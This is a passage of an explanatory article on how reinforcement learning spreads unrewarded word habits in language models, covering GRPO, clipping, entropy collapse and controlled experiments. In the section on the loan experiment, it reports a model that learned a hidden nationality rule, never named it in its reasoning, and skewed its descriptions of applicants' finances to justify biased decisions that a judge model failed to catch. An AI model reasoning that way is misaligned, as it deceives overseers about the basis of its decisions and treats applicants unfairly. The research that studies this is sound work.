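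Chance has more lopsided effects on hard problems. When only one rollout in eight succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and gives each failure −0.38. A useless word that appears in one of the eight therefore has a one-in-eight chance of a large push upwards and a seven-in-eight chance of a small push downwards, although the average push is still zero. Suppose a thousand odd phrases each appear in one rollout in each of three such groups. About two of them will be in the winning rollout all three times, and someone who examines the finished model will notice only those two.

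The effect of a lucky start again depends on how the model's choices are set up. A word with its own parameter keeps drifting at random. If its score competes with that of another successful option, a lucky lead helps it grow further, because the word now appears in more rollouts and gets a larger average push. Geodesic simulated this by starting its two best actions with equal probability and training on small samples. Different runs ended with very different mixtures of the two. The spread was wider with small batches and a high learning rate than with large batches and a low one.

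Lochab and colleagues ran a similar test of GRPO on a policy with a fixed list of possible outputs, three of them correct. When the correct outputs started with equal probability, training amplified whichever happened to be overrepresented in the samples, and the policy collapsed onto an arbitrary correct output.

They compare the process to a Pólya urn, in which someone draws a colored ball, puts it back and adds another of the same color. The comparison helps explain why luck matters, because early draws have a lasting influence. But in the standard urn the colors settle into a random mixture, and no color takes over completely. The urn is therefore closer to the version of GRPO in which only chance changes the ratio. Collapse onto one option requires the extra push that common options get in Geodesic's model.

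A random fall in a word's probability can last longer than a random rise, because training has few opportunities to correct it. A word with a 2% chance of appearing in each rollout appears in about 15% of groups of eight rollouts. At 0.1%, it appears in fewer than 1%. Lochab and colleagues conclude that a solution whose probability is far below one divided by the group size cannot recover. That is reasonable for a solution to one particular problem, but too strong for a word that a model could use on any problem, which can recover slowly. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 512 rollouts at a time, and if each had a 0.1% chance of containing a word, the word would appear in about 40% of training steps.

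### Words that follow good reasoning

A useless word can also become more common without any change in how the model chooses it. Suppose a model writes "wait" after 20% of its good reasoning and 5% of its bad reasoning, and the word has no effect. At first, half of the rollouts contain good reasoning, so the word appears in 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5% of them. Training then raises the share of good reasoning to 90%, and the word appears in 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 5% = 18.5%.

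This kind of hitchhiking doesn't need the feedback loop to act on the word.

If the two rates stay fixed, the word's frequency can rise at most fourfold, from 5% to 20% of rollouts. A word that goes from nearly absent to constant use needs another explanation, unless the good reasoning it follows was also nearly absent at the start. A researcher can check this by counting the word separately after good and bad reasoning at several checkpoints. If the overall frequency rises while both rates stay the same, the change in reasoning explains the whole increase. If the rate after good reasoning also rises, something else is also making the word more likely, such as luck, spillover from other updates or a real benefit.

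Soubki and colleagues express this with the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price introduced in 1970 to describe how a trait changes from one generation to the next. For a trait that depends only on the text, the equation is

$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

T is the average level of the trait, s is its level in a particular rollout, and ω is the factor by which an update multiplies that rollout's probability. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. In the "wait" example, training multiplies the probability of rollouts with good reasoning by 1.8 and of those with bad reasoning by 0.2. The covariance is 0.06, which is exactly the rise from 12.5% to 18.5%.

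To see how an unrewarded trait behaves, Soubki and colleagues simulated a policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Each answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of earning a reward, and some answers also had a trait that didn't affect the reward. They trained the policy with GRPO for 2,000 updates, varying the correlation between the trait and quality. The trait became more common when it was correlated with high quality and less common when it was correlated with low quality. If none of the answers had the trait, it couldn't spread.

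The simulation shows that a trait can spread without contributing to reward, because the experimenters designed the trait to contribute nothing. The Price equation can't show whether a real word contributes to reward, because the equation holds for every kind of update. A word that spreads has a positive covariance with ω whether it spreads by luck, by raising reward, or by hitchhiking on something else that raises reward. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes between checkpoints, not to forecast them.

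The same process can remove habits. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model for Indian languages, warns that a convention learned in supervised fine-tuning can disappear quickly during reinforcement learning if no reward covers it, even while the model gets better at reasoning. The mathematics doesn't make unrewarded habits grow more often than they shrink, but the ones that grow are easier to notice.

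### When the growth stops

All of these routes depend on differences in reward within a group, so they have no effect in groups where every rollout succeeds. With eight rollouts per group and a success rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups have identical scores. At 90%, about 43% of groups consist entirely of successes, and at 99% about 92% do. These effects on wording therefore become rarer as the model masters its training problems.

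Once a model always succeeds, its mixture of wordings can stay the same indefinitely. Lochab and colleagues prove that every policy that gives only correct answers is a stationary point of training, whether it always uses the same solution or spreads its probability evenly over a hundred solutions. A useless word that appears in 30% of rollouts by then will stay near 30%, because rewarding success no longer makes the word more or less common. Vestigial reasoning could therefore outlast whatever first made it common. A length penalty would still affect the word's frequency, since correct rollouts of different lengths would get different rewards.

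Developers often prolong this growth. The training program for the Indian-language model discards any group in which all the rewards are equal and samples another in its place. This avoids wasting computation on problems the model can no longer learn from, but it also lets every group in an update strengthen or weaken a word, even when the model already solves most of its problems. Adding harder problems would have a similar effect, because the model would fail some of them, creating new differences in reward.

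Geodesic has proposed an experiment that would test several of these predictions. Researchers would fine-tune versions of a model to call code bugs "goblins" in their reasoning, each in a different share of its rollouts. They would then train each version with a reward that ignores the word, and measure how often it still appears. If the rich-get-richer result carries over to language models, versions that start with the word in most of their successful rollouts should come to use it more, and versions that start with it in only a few should use it less. If the ratio-preserving prediction is closer to the truth, each version should use the word about as often as it did at the start, apart from chance variation.

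## How training narrows a model's choice of words

If common wordings displace equally good rare ones during training, as they do in Geodesic's toy model, a language model's word choices should narrow. Researchers have measured this narrowing in many training runs, usually as a fall in entropy.

Entropy describes how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

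Suppose a model chooses among "so", "thus" and "hence" with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The entropy, using natural logarithms, is 1.03 nats. If training shifts the probabilities to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the entropy falls to 0.61 nats. Raising e to the entropy gives the number of equally likely words that would have the same entropy, which is about 2.8 before training and 1.8 after.

Published figures are averages over every position in many responses, and most positions leave little choice. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. Before reinforcement learning, a single token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions. After 360 training steps, this was true at 92% of positions.

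### Why entropy falls

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained eleven open models from four families. Entropy dropped sharply early in training and kept falling whenever they did nothing to prevent it. They report that in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gains in score.

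Their explanation is a formula for the change in entropy after one small update of size η:

$$H(\pi_{\text{new}})-H(\pi_{\text{old}})\approx-\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big(\log\pi_{\text{old}}(a),\,A(a)\big)$$

Here a is a possible next token and A(a) is its average advantage. When likely tokens tend to have higher advantages than unlikely ones, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. In the example above, if "so" has an advantage of +0.2 and the other two words have −0.2, the covariance is 0.067, so entropy falls by 0.067 times the step size. If instead "hence", the rarest word, has +0.4 and the others have −0.1, the covariance is −0.058 and entropy rises.

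Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive for most of training. This is plausible because a pretrained model's most likely continuation is often sensible.

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, agree about the direction of the effect but dispute the formula's accuracy. In their GRPO runs on three models, the covariance estimate had almost no correlation with the measured changes in entropy (0.05 at most). They attribute this to an assumption that every question in a batch has the same entropy. Their replacement works token by token and had a correlation of about 0.4. These results conflict with the exact match that Cui and colleagues reported, so the covariance formula is safer for explaining why entropy falls than for predicting how much it will fall at a given step.

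According to the token-by-token formula, rewarding a token lowers entropy if its probability is above e⁻ᴴ and raises entropy if it is below. With the three synonyms at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this threshold is 0.36, and only a reward for "so", at 0.5, narrows the choice. Penalizing a token has the opposite effect.

Jin and colleagues tested which rollouts cause entropy to fall. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with GRPO on about 17,000 problems. Standard training reduced its entropy from about 0.37 to 0.018. Entropy fell to 0.015 when they trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantage, and rose to 0.88 when they used only tokens with zero or negative advantage.

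Likely tokens appear most often in rollouts, so successes mainly strengthen them, while failures counteract this. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that independently supports this account. When the training data was split by reward size, most of the entropy loss came from the high-reward samples.

Much of that loss may come from reinforcing tokens that the model was already very likely to choose. *UloRL* (2025) excluded from training the tokens in correct answers whose probability was already above a high threshold. Entropy then rose during training in all three models tested, whereas it fell in the ordinary runs.

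Cui and colleagues concluded that models trade entropy for better performance. They fitted the equation R = −a·eᴴ + b, where R is the test score, H is entropy, and a and b are constants for a given model, so the score reaches its ceiling when entropy reaches zero. Jin and colleagues found no such fixed trade-off. When they added a bonus that kept entropy near its starting level, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition still rose, and to a higher level than without the bonus, which suggests that a model can get better at mathematics without narrowing its wording.

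### How clipping favors common words

Part of the narrowing comes from clipping, a safeguard in the training algorithm. PPO and GRPO usually make several updates from one batch of rollouts, and clipping keeps those updates from moving the policy too far from the version that generated the batch.

1. The training program records the probability that the model gave each token when it wrote the batch.
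2. After the first update, the program divides each token's current probability by the recorded one. This ratio, r, starts at 1.
3. If a token has a positive advantage and r has passed an upper limit, usually 1.2, the program stops pushing that token up.
4. If a token has a negative advantage and r has fallen below a lower limit, usually 0.8, the program stops pushing it down.

In symbols, each token contributes

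$$\min\big(rA,\ \operatorname{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\big)$$

to the objective, and both values of ε are usually 0.2. If the program makes only one update per batch, r is always 1 and clipping does nothing.

The upper limit affects rare words much more than common ones. A word with a probability of 90% cannot reach it, because 1.2 times 90% is 108%, while a word at 1% reaches it at 1.2%. Suppose a coin flip decides each reward. Without clipping, the random increases and decreases in a rare word's probability would cancel on average. The upper limit cuts some of the increases short, which makes the rare word less likely and lowers entropy. The lower limit cuts some of the decreases short, which makes the rare word more likely and raises entropy.

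Park and colleagues measured the two effects directly. They gave a model one ordinary update, made four identical copies, and varied only the clipping in each copy's next update. The upper limit lowered entropy by 1.57 thousandths of a nat, and the lower limit raised it by 0.54 thousandths. With both limits, entropy was 0.94 thousandths lower than with neither. This difference is tiny, but a training run contains thousands of updates.

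Their proof requires the model to strongly favor one token at most positions, as trained language models do. In a model with random initial weights, which gives every token about the same probability, clipping had no such bias and entropy stayed roughly constant. In trained models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, random rewards with standard clipping consistently reduced entropy. Clipping is only part of the cause, because with real rewards entropy still fell after Park and colleagues removed the upper limit.

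### Training on coin flips

One experiment suggests that this bias can make a model use a particular word more often. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and randomly gave each response a reward of 1 or 0. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Training with correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points.

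Training with random rewards raised the share of the model's responses containing the word "python" from 65% to 95.6%. The model often writes a short program in its solution and then makes up the output, because it cannot run code. The rewards had no connection with the word or with correct answers, so the word cannot have become more common because it helped the model succeed or happened to appear in successful responses. When Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping, in three different ways, the share did not show the same rise over 650 steps.

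In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the word "python" marks a method that helps the model answer correctly. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for the rest, and making the model start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points. Strengthening the method therefore improved the score, even though the reward depended on neither the word nor the method. The same opening lowered accuracy by 19.4 points in Qwen2.5-7B, a related general-purpose model. With correct rewards, "python" first became more common in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, then gradually declined as the model improved at reasoning in plain language, whereas random rewards would have kept the habit.

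Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, and later work has questioned what they did for Qwen:

- **Familiar test problems.** *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen MATH-500 problems in pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards made training unstable.
- **Unreliable gains.** Oertell and colleagues found that training on random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it. They put the reported gains down to quirks of the algorithms and of the evaluation.
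- **The role of clipping.** Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment several times. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They also saw gains in a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, but not in the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and suggest that models which already answer most problems correctly benefit more.

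*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, includes another result that is hard to reconcile with a general benefit. Experimenters trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO, which also clips, and reversed the rewards for half of all questions. The rewards then carried no useful information on average, and the model learned nothing.

Chen and colleagues calculate that the ordinary random push in each update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal. But that ratio is for a single update. Over many updates, random pushes add up only with the square root of the number of updates, while a steady bias grows in proportion to that number. If the whole correction pointed the same way each time, it would catch up after about 300 updates, the length of the main runs in *Spurious Rewards*. The correction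 is unlikely to be that consistent, but its small size in one update does not rule out a meaningful effect over a full run.

The 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism to future work. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues present clipping bias as the explanation. Their critics have a good case that it doesn't explain the higher scores. Its effect on entropy is much better established, because Chen and colleagues also found that, under random rewards, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. The covariance formula predicts no change in either case, because a random reward is uncorrelated with a token's probability. The formula leaves out clipping and the smaller effects of chance.

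### Attempts to preserve variety

The simplest remedy is to raise the upper clipping limit, for example from 1.2 to 1.28, so that rare tokens in successful rollouts can gain more probability. Cui and colleagues instead target the small share of tokens with the highest covariance. Their Clip-Cov method leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and their KL-Cov method penalizes changes in the tokens' probabilities. Jin and colleagues used average scores on five mathematics benchmarks to compare these methods with an entropy bonus and with their own method, which gives successful rollouts less weight whenever entropy falls below a target.

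| Training method | Entropy | Average accuracy | At least one of 64 attempts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | about 0.37 | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| Standard GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Entropy bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Less weight on successes, target 0.2 | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |
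| Randomly ignoring a few tokens from successes | 0.058 | 44.9% | 73.1% |

All the remedies preserved entropy, and none changed average accuracy by much. They had a larger effect on the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds, which depends on the model trying different approaches. Park and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without the upper clipping limit. The chance of at least one success in 32 attempts rose from 53.5% to 58.5%, while average accuracy barely changed.

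Cui and colleagues had better results with their own methods. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), their page in the verl training library's documentation, KL-Cov raised average accuracy from 38.6% to 40.6% in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% in a 32-billion-parameter model. Jin and colleagues' main comparison used a 7-billion-parameter model, so it does not test the larger gain. Still, in the last row of the table, ignoring tokens at random gave nearly the same average accuracy as Clip-Cov, which raises doubt about the value of careful targeting.

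A popular way to encourage exploration is to give larger advantages to tokens at positions where entropy is high. Hao and colleagues showed that this can backfire because it magnifies whatever change in entropy is already happening, so entropy falls faster once it has begun to fall. Their alternative, STEER, reduces the weight of tokens whose updates would change entropy most. They report that it outperformed earlier methods on nine mathematics and programming benchmarks.

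### From entropy to vocabulary

Entropy collapse can entrench a habit. Once a word such as "python" appears in most responses, both the rich-get-richer effect and the upper clipping limit tend to make it more common, and the alternatives appear in too few rollouts to recover quickly. This could explain why a habit becomes more uniform late in training, or why it persists after its original cause is gone.

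When a model concentrates on the words it already uses most, rare words become rarer, so this concentration does not explain how a word such as "marinade" became common. A rare word spreads only if something else makes it more common, such as a link with reward, a run of luck or a new kind of reasoning that it accompanies. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which the cause was a faulty reward. A language model that served as judge tended to approve responses with stock openings, and the model in training came to produce "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs.

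Clipping slows a rare word's rise but does not prevent it, because the limit applies to each batch separately. Even if a word's probability could grow by at most a factor of 1.2 per batch, it could go from 0.1% to 50% in 35 batches. The remedies may even help odd words spread. A higher upper limit lets the probability of every rare token in a successful rollout rise further per batch, whether the token begins a new method of proof or is an irrelevant word such as "marinade".

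Average entropy cannot show which words a model has come to favor. Suppose that at some position a model writes "override" 99.9% of the time and "marinade" 0.1% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.008 nats. If training gradually swaps the two probabilities, entropy rises to 0.69 nats when the words are equally likely and then returns to 0.008. Someone who compared entropy only at the first and last checkpoints would see no change.

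A few 2026 studies measured the variety of the text itself. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps and sampled 32 answers to each of 300 training problems at several checkpoints. They counted distinct sequences of one to five words or symbols, correcting for length. Variety fell steadily, both among answers to the same problem and across all problems. It fell under both GRPO and DAPO, a training recipe that uses the higher upper clipping limit. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, DAPO left entropy above its starting level. Higher entropy may therefore not guarantee more varied wording, although the two studies started from different models.

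The narrowing also affects meaning. *BODHI* (2026) compares models trained by reinforcement learning with related models trained to imitate another model's text. The experimenters sampled 128 continuations from each of 200 shared beginnings and grouped them by meaning. The models trained by reinforcement learning produced fewer distinct groups, and their largest group held a larger share of the continuations.

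Zhang and colleagues also collected three-token sequences that appeared in at least half of the answers to a problem, and used the language model GPT-4o to sort them by type. The number of sequences containing algebra or other symbolic work grew fastest, from 856 at training step 50 to 4,673 at step 200 over 50 training problems. On problems outside the training set, it rose from 840 to 3,476. The number of stock phrases such as "Let's denote the" grew more slowly. Some of this convergence is probably harmless, since correct solutions to the same problem often need the same equations. The method would also miss many token habits. For example, if a model used "marinade" in a tenth of its answers to every problem, the word would never reach the threshold of one half.

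## Training experiments that follow a habit from start to finish

In a controlled experiment, researchers choose the reward and measure the model's text before and after training. *Do models say what they learn?* (Andy Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes such an experiment with invented loan applications. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, read a description of each applicant, reasoned in writing and then recommended approval or rejection. Its instructions were to assess whether the applicant was likely to repay the loan, but the reward depended on a hidden rule, such as approving every Canadian and rejecting every American.

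A program drew each applicant's age, gender, nationality, education and occupation at random. Incomes ranged from $50,000 to $65,000, expenses were close to income, and every applicant asked for $5,000. Only the attribute in the hidden rule predicted the right answer. Arditi and colleagues trained the model with GRPO, comparing eight responses to each application. A response earned 2 points for a correct recommendation and up to 1 more for following the required format, regardless of the content of its reasoning.

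The model learned the nationality rule within about 150 steps, and afterwards followed it in 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. Its reasoning never gave nationality as a factor in the decision. "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 42.8% of responses before training and 43.9% after, usually in an opening recap of the applicant's details. When the hidden rule concerned gender, mentions of gender rose from about 75% to about 98%.

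These are counts of ordinary words in a run where the experimenters knew exactly what earned reward, and the two attributes behaved quite differently. Mentions of gender may have risen by luck, or because successful responses tended to open with a fuller recap. Repeating the applicant's gender may also have helped the model by putting it closer to the final answer. The counts alone can't distinguish these explanations.

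### Reasoning that went with correct answers

Arditi and colleagues also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether each response used the attribute to justify its recommendation. For each rule, they measured how strongly such justifications correlated with correct answers before training. Training tended to make these justifications more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. The changes were modest, even though the hidden attribute determined almost every decision by the end of training.

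In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Biddulph points out that an untrained model that discusses income will probably treat a surplus as a reason to approve. If the hidden rule is to approve applicants with a positive net income, that reasoning would lead to correct answers and training would strengthen it. If the rule is to approve those with a negative net income, the same reasoning would lead to wrong answers. Training would then strengthen responses that ignore income or play down its importance, because they do better.

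The model trained on the second rule did learn to downplay income. It described a surplus of $90 as leaving very little room for more debt, and a deficit of $940 as not significant. GPT-4o-mini correctly counted such responses as relying on net income, but because it judged each one separately, it did not detect that the trained model applied opposite standards to different applicants.

The correlation result supports the prediction that a pattern's initial link with reward determines whether it becomes more or less common. It is weaker evidence for hitchhiking, because under the sensible rule the reasoning helps produce the correct answer. A model that has just written that an applicant's surplus is a good sign is more likely to approve the loan.

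Arditi and colleagues also note that training can hardly reinforce explicit appeals to nationality if the model never makes any at the start. Biddulph adds that a model may learn to apply the rule within a single forward pass before explicit statements of the rule become common. The final mixture of these two ways of solving the task depends on how far each has developed when training settles.

### Whether the trained model needed its reasoning

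Biddulph predicted that the fully trained loan model would give similar answers without reasoning. Arditi tested this by making the model start its response with the recommendation. The table gives the results of this test and of an earlier one in which Arditi and colleagues changed the applicant's nationality but kept the model's reasoning.

| Test of the trained model | Result |
|---|---|
| Normal reasoning | 99.5% of answers follow the rule |
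| Immediate answer, original instructions | 73.6% follow the rule |
| Immediate answer, instructions that don't ask for reasoning | 81.3% follow the rule |
| Nationality reversed, original reasoning kept | About 85% of recommendations stay the same |
| Nationality reversed, original reasoning kept, more reasoning allowed | 75% stay the same |

Biddulph concludes from the immediate answers that the reasoning is vestigial, since the model can answer correctly without it most of the time. On this view, accuracy falls only because the model always reasoned before answering during training, so answering immediately is unfamiliar. The second prompt gives this some support, because the model recovered 7.7 of the 25.9 percentage points it had lost once the instructions stopped asking for reasoning.

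Alternatively, the remaining loss in accuracy may mean that the model partly relies on its reasoning to reach the answer. The loss is larger than it looks, because half of the applicants are Canadian and a coin flip would follow the rule 50% of the time. Suppose the model knows the answer for a fraction k of applications and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/2. Without reasoning, accuracies of 73.6% and 81.3% give k values of 47% and 63%, compared with 99% when the model reasons.

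The tests with reversed nationality are harder to reconcile with the idea that the reasoning is useless. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, replaced "Canadian" with "American" or the reverse in the application, and had the model give its recommendation again. If the reasoning made no difference, nearly every recommendation should have flipped, but only about 15% did.

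The model had learned to describe the same finances differently depending on the applicant's nationality, so its reasoning could guide the answer without naming a nationality. In one pair of applications, identical except for nationality, the applicant was 65 and spent $1,090 more than he earned. The model called the deficit a minor concern for the Canadian, but wrote that it could indicate financial strain for the American and that the risk of default was relatively high.

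One reader of the post argued that the model had in effect decided before it wrote the reasoning, and that the final answer then relied on the reasoning as a record of that decision because the two had always agreed during training. By this argument, a model trained on applications paired with mismatched reasoning would learn to ignore the reasoning. At this reader's suggestion, Arditi let the model continue reasoning after the switch. The added reasoning sometimes led it to the other recommendation, which lowered the share of unchanged answers to 75%.

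Biddulph's essay mentions a similar possibility, that a model might put some indicator of nationality into its reasoning and read it back when answering, and treats this as internal reasoning with extra steps. That is fair if the question is whether the reasoning honestly explains the decision. But whether the model reads the indicator back matters for how words spread. If "minor" makes approval more likely and "strain" makes rejection more likely, each word raises the chance of reward when used for the right applicant. Such words are useful to the trained model, so they aren't hitchhikers, even if another model could manage without them.

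Researchers could test how much of the lost accuracy comes from the unfamiliar format by teaching the trained model to answer immediately on unrelated tasks, with no further loan applications, and then repeating the measurement. Biddulph's explanation would be right if accuracy on loans rose to nearly 99%, whereas a result still around 80% would mean that the model needs its reasoning to be more accurate.

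### Hints and internal features

The loan experiment measured traits mainly at the beginning and end of training. Soubki and colleagues tracked them throughout training to test the Price equation on language models. At each step, they sampled responses from the current model and computed how much the next update changed each response's probability. They used the covariance between those changes and the trait to predict how the trait's average level would change, then compared the predictions with measurements from fresh responses.

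In the first experiment, a model with half a billion parameters answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions and was rewarded only for correct answers. In all but one set of runs, each prompt included a suggested answer from "another person". The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses to each question.

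To measure how much suggestions swayed the model, Soubki and colleagues gave it 512 test questions, each with two different wrong suggestions. They counted how much more often it chose a wrong answer when the prompt suggested that answer than when the prompt suggested the other one. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. For models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no suggestions, the effect was close to zero at the end of training. On a scale where 1 means following every wrong suggestion, the predicted total change was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

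Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking because the model is not directly rewarded for following suggestions. In the runs where the habit spread, however, following them helped the model earn the reward, at least until it could do the arithmetic more reliably itself. Guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time, while copying a suggestion that is right half the time succeeds 50% of the time. In the runs with 25% suggestion accuracy, which serve as a control, copying was no better than guessing, and the habit did not spread.

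In the second experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked the internal activity of a two-billion-parameter model as it learned to solve school mathematics problems. They used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break this activity into thousands of features, each of which responds to some pattern in the text. Before training, they chose 15 features: the five with the strongest positive correlation with reward, the five with the strongest negative correlation, and five with a correlation near zero. Over 20 updates, the first group generally became more active and the second less active. The third stayed near its starting level overall, although some of its features changed temporarily.

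The predictions for each update had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes, but they are not forecasts, because each one uses the model's probabilities from after the update. The correlation with reward before training is more informative about token habits, because it indicated the direction of later change. Most of that change had happened by the third to fifth update, while accuracy kept improving.

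Both results have limits. A feature's score was its highest activation anywhere in the response, so a response could score higher just by being longer. Soubki and colleagues considered only features that were active in at least 10% of samples, which would exclude something as rare as "marinade" was at first. As with the loan reasoning, a feature linked with reward may reflect a step that helps solve the problem.

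In another controlled experiment, this one on rare behavior, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) had models play games in which a key usually worked but switching to a hammer was sometimes better. Reinforcement learning moved the models' decisions towards the better choice in all six combinations of training objective and group size, even when the key was more familiar, and although most rewarded games involved the key. On new problems, training closed between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between the starting model and the best possible policy.

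But when the starting model almost never switched to the hammer, training reduced the hammer's small probability by between a quarter and a half. Successful games with the key kept making the model more likely to choose the key, and there were too few games with the hammer to show its value. A better option can therefore overtake a common one, but only if the model tries it often enough. An odd word that starts out very rare faces the same obstacle, and unlike the hammer, it has no benefit to help it recover.

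### Dividing a change into its causes

The full Price equation has a second term, which covers changes in the trait score s of a fixed text:

$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)+\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

Soubki and colleagues call the first term selection and the second transmission. Selection occurs when an update makes some texts more probable than others. Transmission is always zero for a word, since a text that contains "wait" still contains it after the update. It matters for traits inside the network, because an update can change how the model represents the same text. In the experiment with internal features, the researchers removed transmission by training only the layers after the one they measured.

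A hitchhiking word would therefore appear entirely in the selection term, as would any other word that spreads. To separate some of the causes, a researcher can sort the rollouts by the kind of reasoning they contain, K, and apply a standard identity for covariances:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)=\operatorname{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[\omega\mid K],\,\mathbb{E}[s\mid K]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s\mid K)\big]$$

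The first part is the change that comes from using some kinds of reasoning more often, and the second is the change in how often the word appears within each kind. In the earlier "wait" example, better reasoning alone raised the share of rollouts containing the word from 12.5% to 18.5%, so all six points belong to the first part. If the word's rate after good reasoning had also risen, from 20% to 30%, the share would have reached 27.5%, and the extra nine points would belong to the second part.

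The first part captures the simplest kind of hitchhiking, but the split between the two parts depends on how finely the researcher sorts the reasoning. If "good reasoning" includes both careful and careless solutions, and the word mainly accompanies the careful ones, the second part will include some hitchhiking.

Apollo Research and its coauthors developed Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), a framework for measuring training pressures, and verified it across different reinforcement learning pipelines and models. They mainly want to know which pressure drives each misaligned trait, so that developers can address the cause.

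The variety of the training tasks may also affect which traits spread. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, reasoning about how to earn the reward can win out even from a very low starting probability if the training is diverse enough. The boundary between winning and losing is roughly a straight line on log-log axes, so each tenfold cut in the starting probability requires multiplying the diversity by about the same factor.

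The likely reason is that a general strategy gets useful feedback from rollouts in every environment. With 100 equally common environments, a specialized trick that works in only one of them gets useful feedback from 1% of the rollouts.

Training on more varied tasks could either spread or suppress a useless word. A word such as "wait" can appear on any problem, so it could spread widely if it accompanied good reasoning in every subject. But a word that follows good reasoning in algebra might follow confused reasoning in programming, and training on both would tend to cancel its gains. More varied training should therefore remove some accidental habits and leave those consistently linked to success. This is an inference from the general argument, and testing it would require counting individual words in runs with different mixtures of tasks.

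### Starting from different mixtures

Researchers can put a trait into the starting model in known amounts instead of waiting for it to appear. Barzdukas and colleagues did this by fine-tuning models on mixtures of transcripts that showed different patterns of behavior. Each resulting checkpoint sometimes followed one pattern and sometimes another. The team then ran reinforcement learning from those checkpoints.

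Geodesic describes the idea with three patterns of thought. One usually fails at the task. The other two succeed equally often in training, but only one of them still does what the developers want in new situations. As in Geodesic's simpler model, whichever successful pattern starts out more common tends to dominate. Because both patterns earn the same reward, the runs look the same during training. According to Geodesic, Barzdukas and colleagues showed that training can have similar effects in real language models, although these were built artificially for the purpose.

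This design comes closer than the loan experiment to testing whether an early lead grows by itself, because the experimenters set the starting mixture and the two successful patterns earn the same reward. It also shows that a rising reward curve does not indicate which of two equally successful habits is spreading.

The result may not carry over to single words. Two solutions that differ only in whether they use "bug" or "goblin" share nearly all their text, so a word's early lead should grow more slowly than a whole behavior pattern's lead, if it grows at all.

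The same caution applies to the other experiments, because copying a suggestion, switching to a hammer and calling a deficit minor all change the answer. An odd word in the middle of a calculation may not change the answer, and a model can stop using the word without giving up its method. The finding most likely to hold for words is that a habit's initial correlation with reward indicates whether the habit becomes more or less common, because that depends only on which rollouts training strengthens and what they contain.

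Geodesic's proposed "goblin" experiment would test words directly. It would train versions of a model that initially use the word in different shares of their rollouts, then measure how the final share depends on the initial one.

The table shows the toy models' predictions. Each version starts by solving 60% of its problems and trains until it solves 99%. The middle column assumes that successes with and without the word have separate scores, as in Geodesic's model. The last column assumes that training preserves the ratio between the two kinds of success.

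| Successes with "goblin" at the start | At the end, if the more common wording pulls ahead | At the end, if the ratio stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 10% |
| 25% | 6% | 25% |
| 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 80% | 60% |
| 75% | 94% | 75% |
| 90% | 98.5% | 90% |

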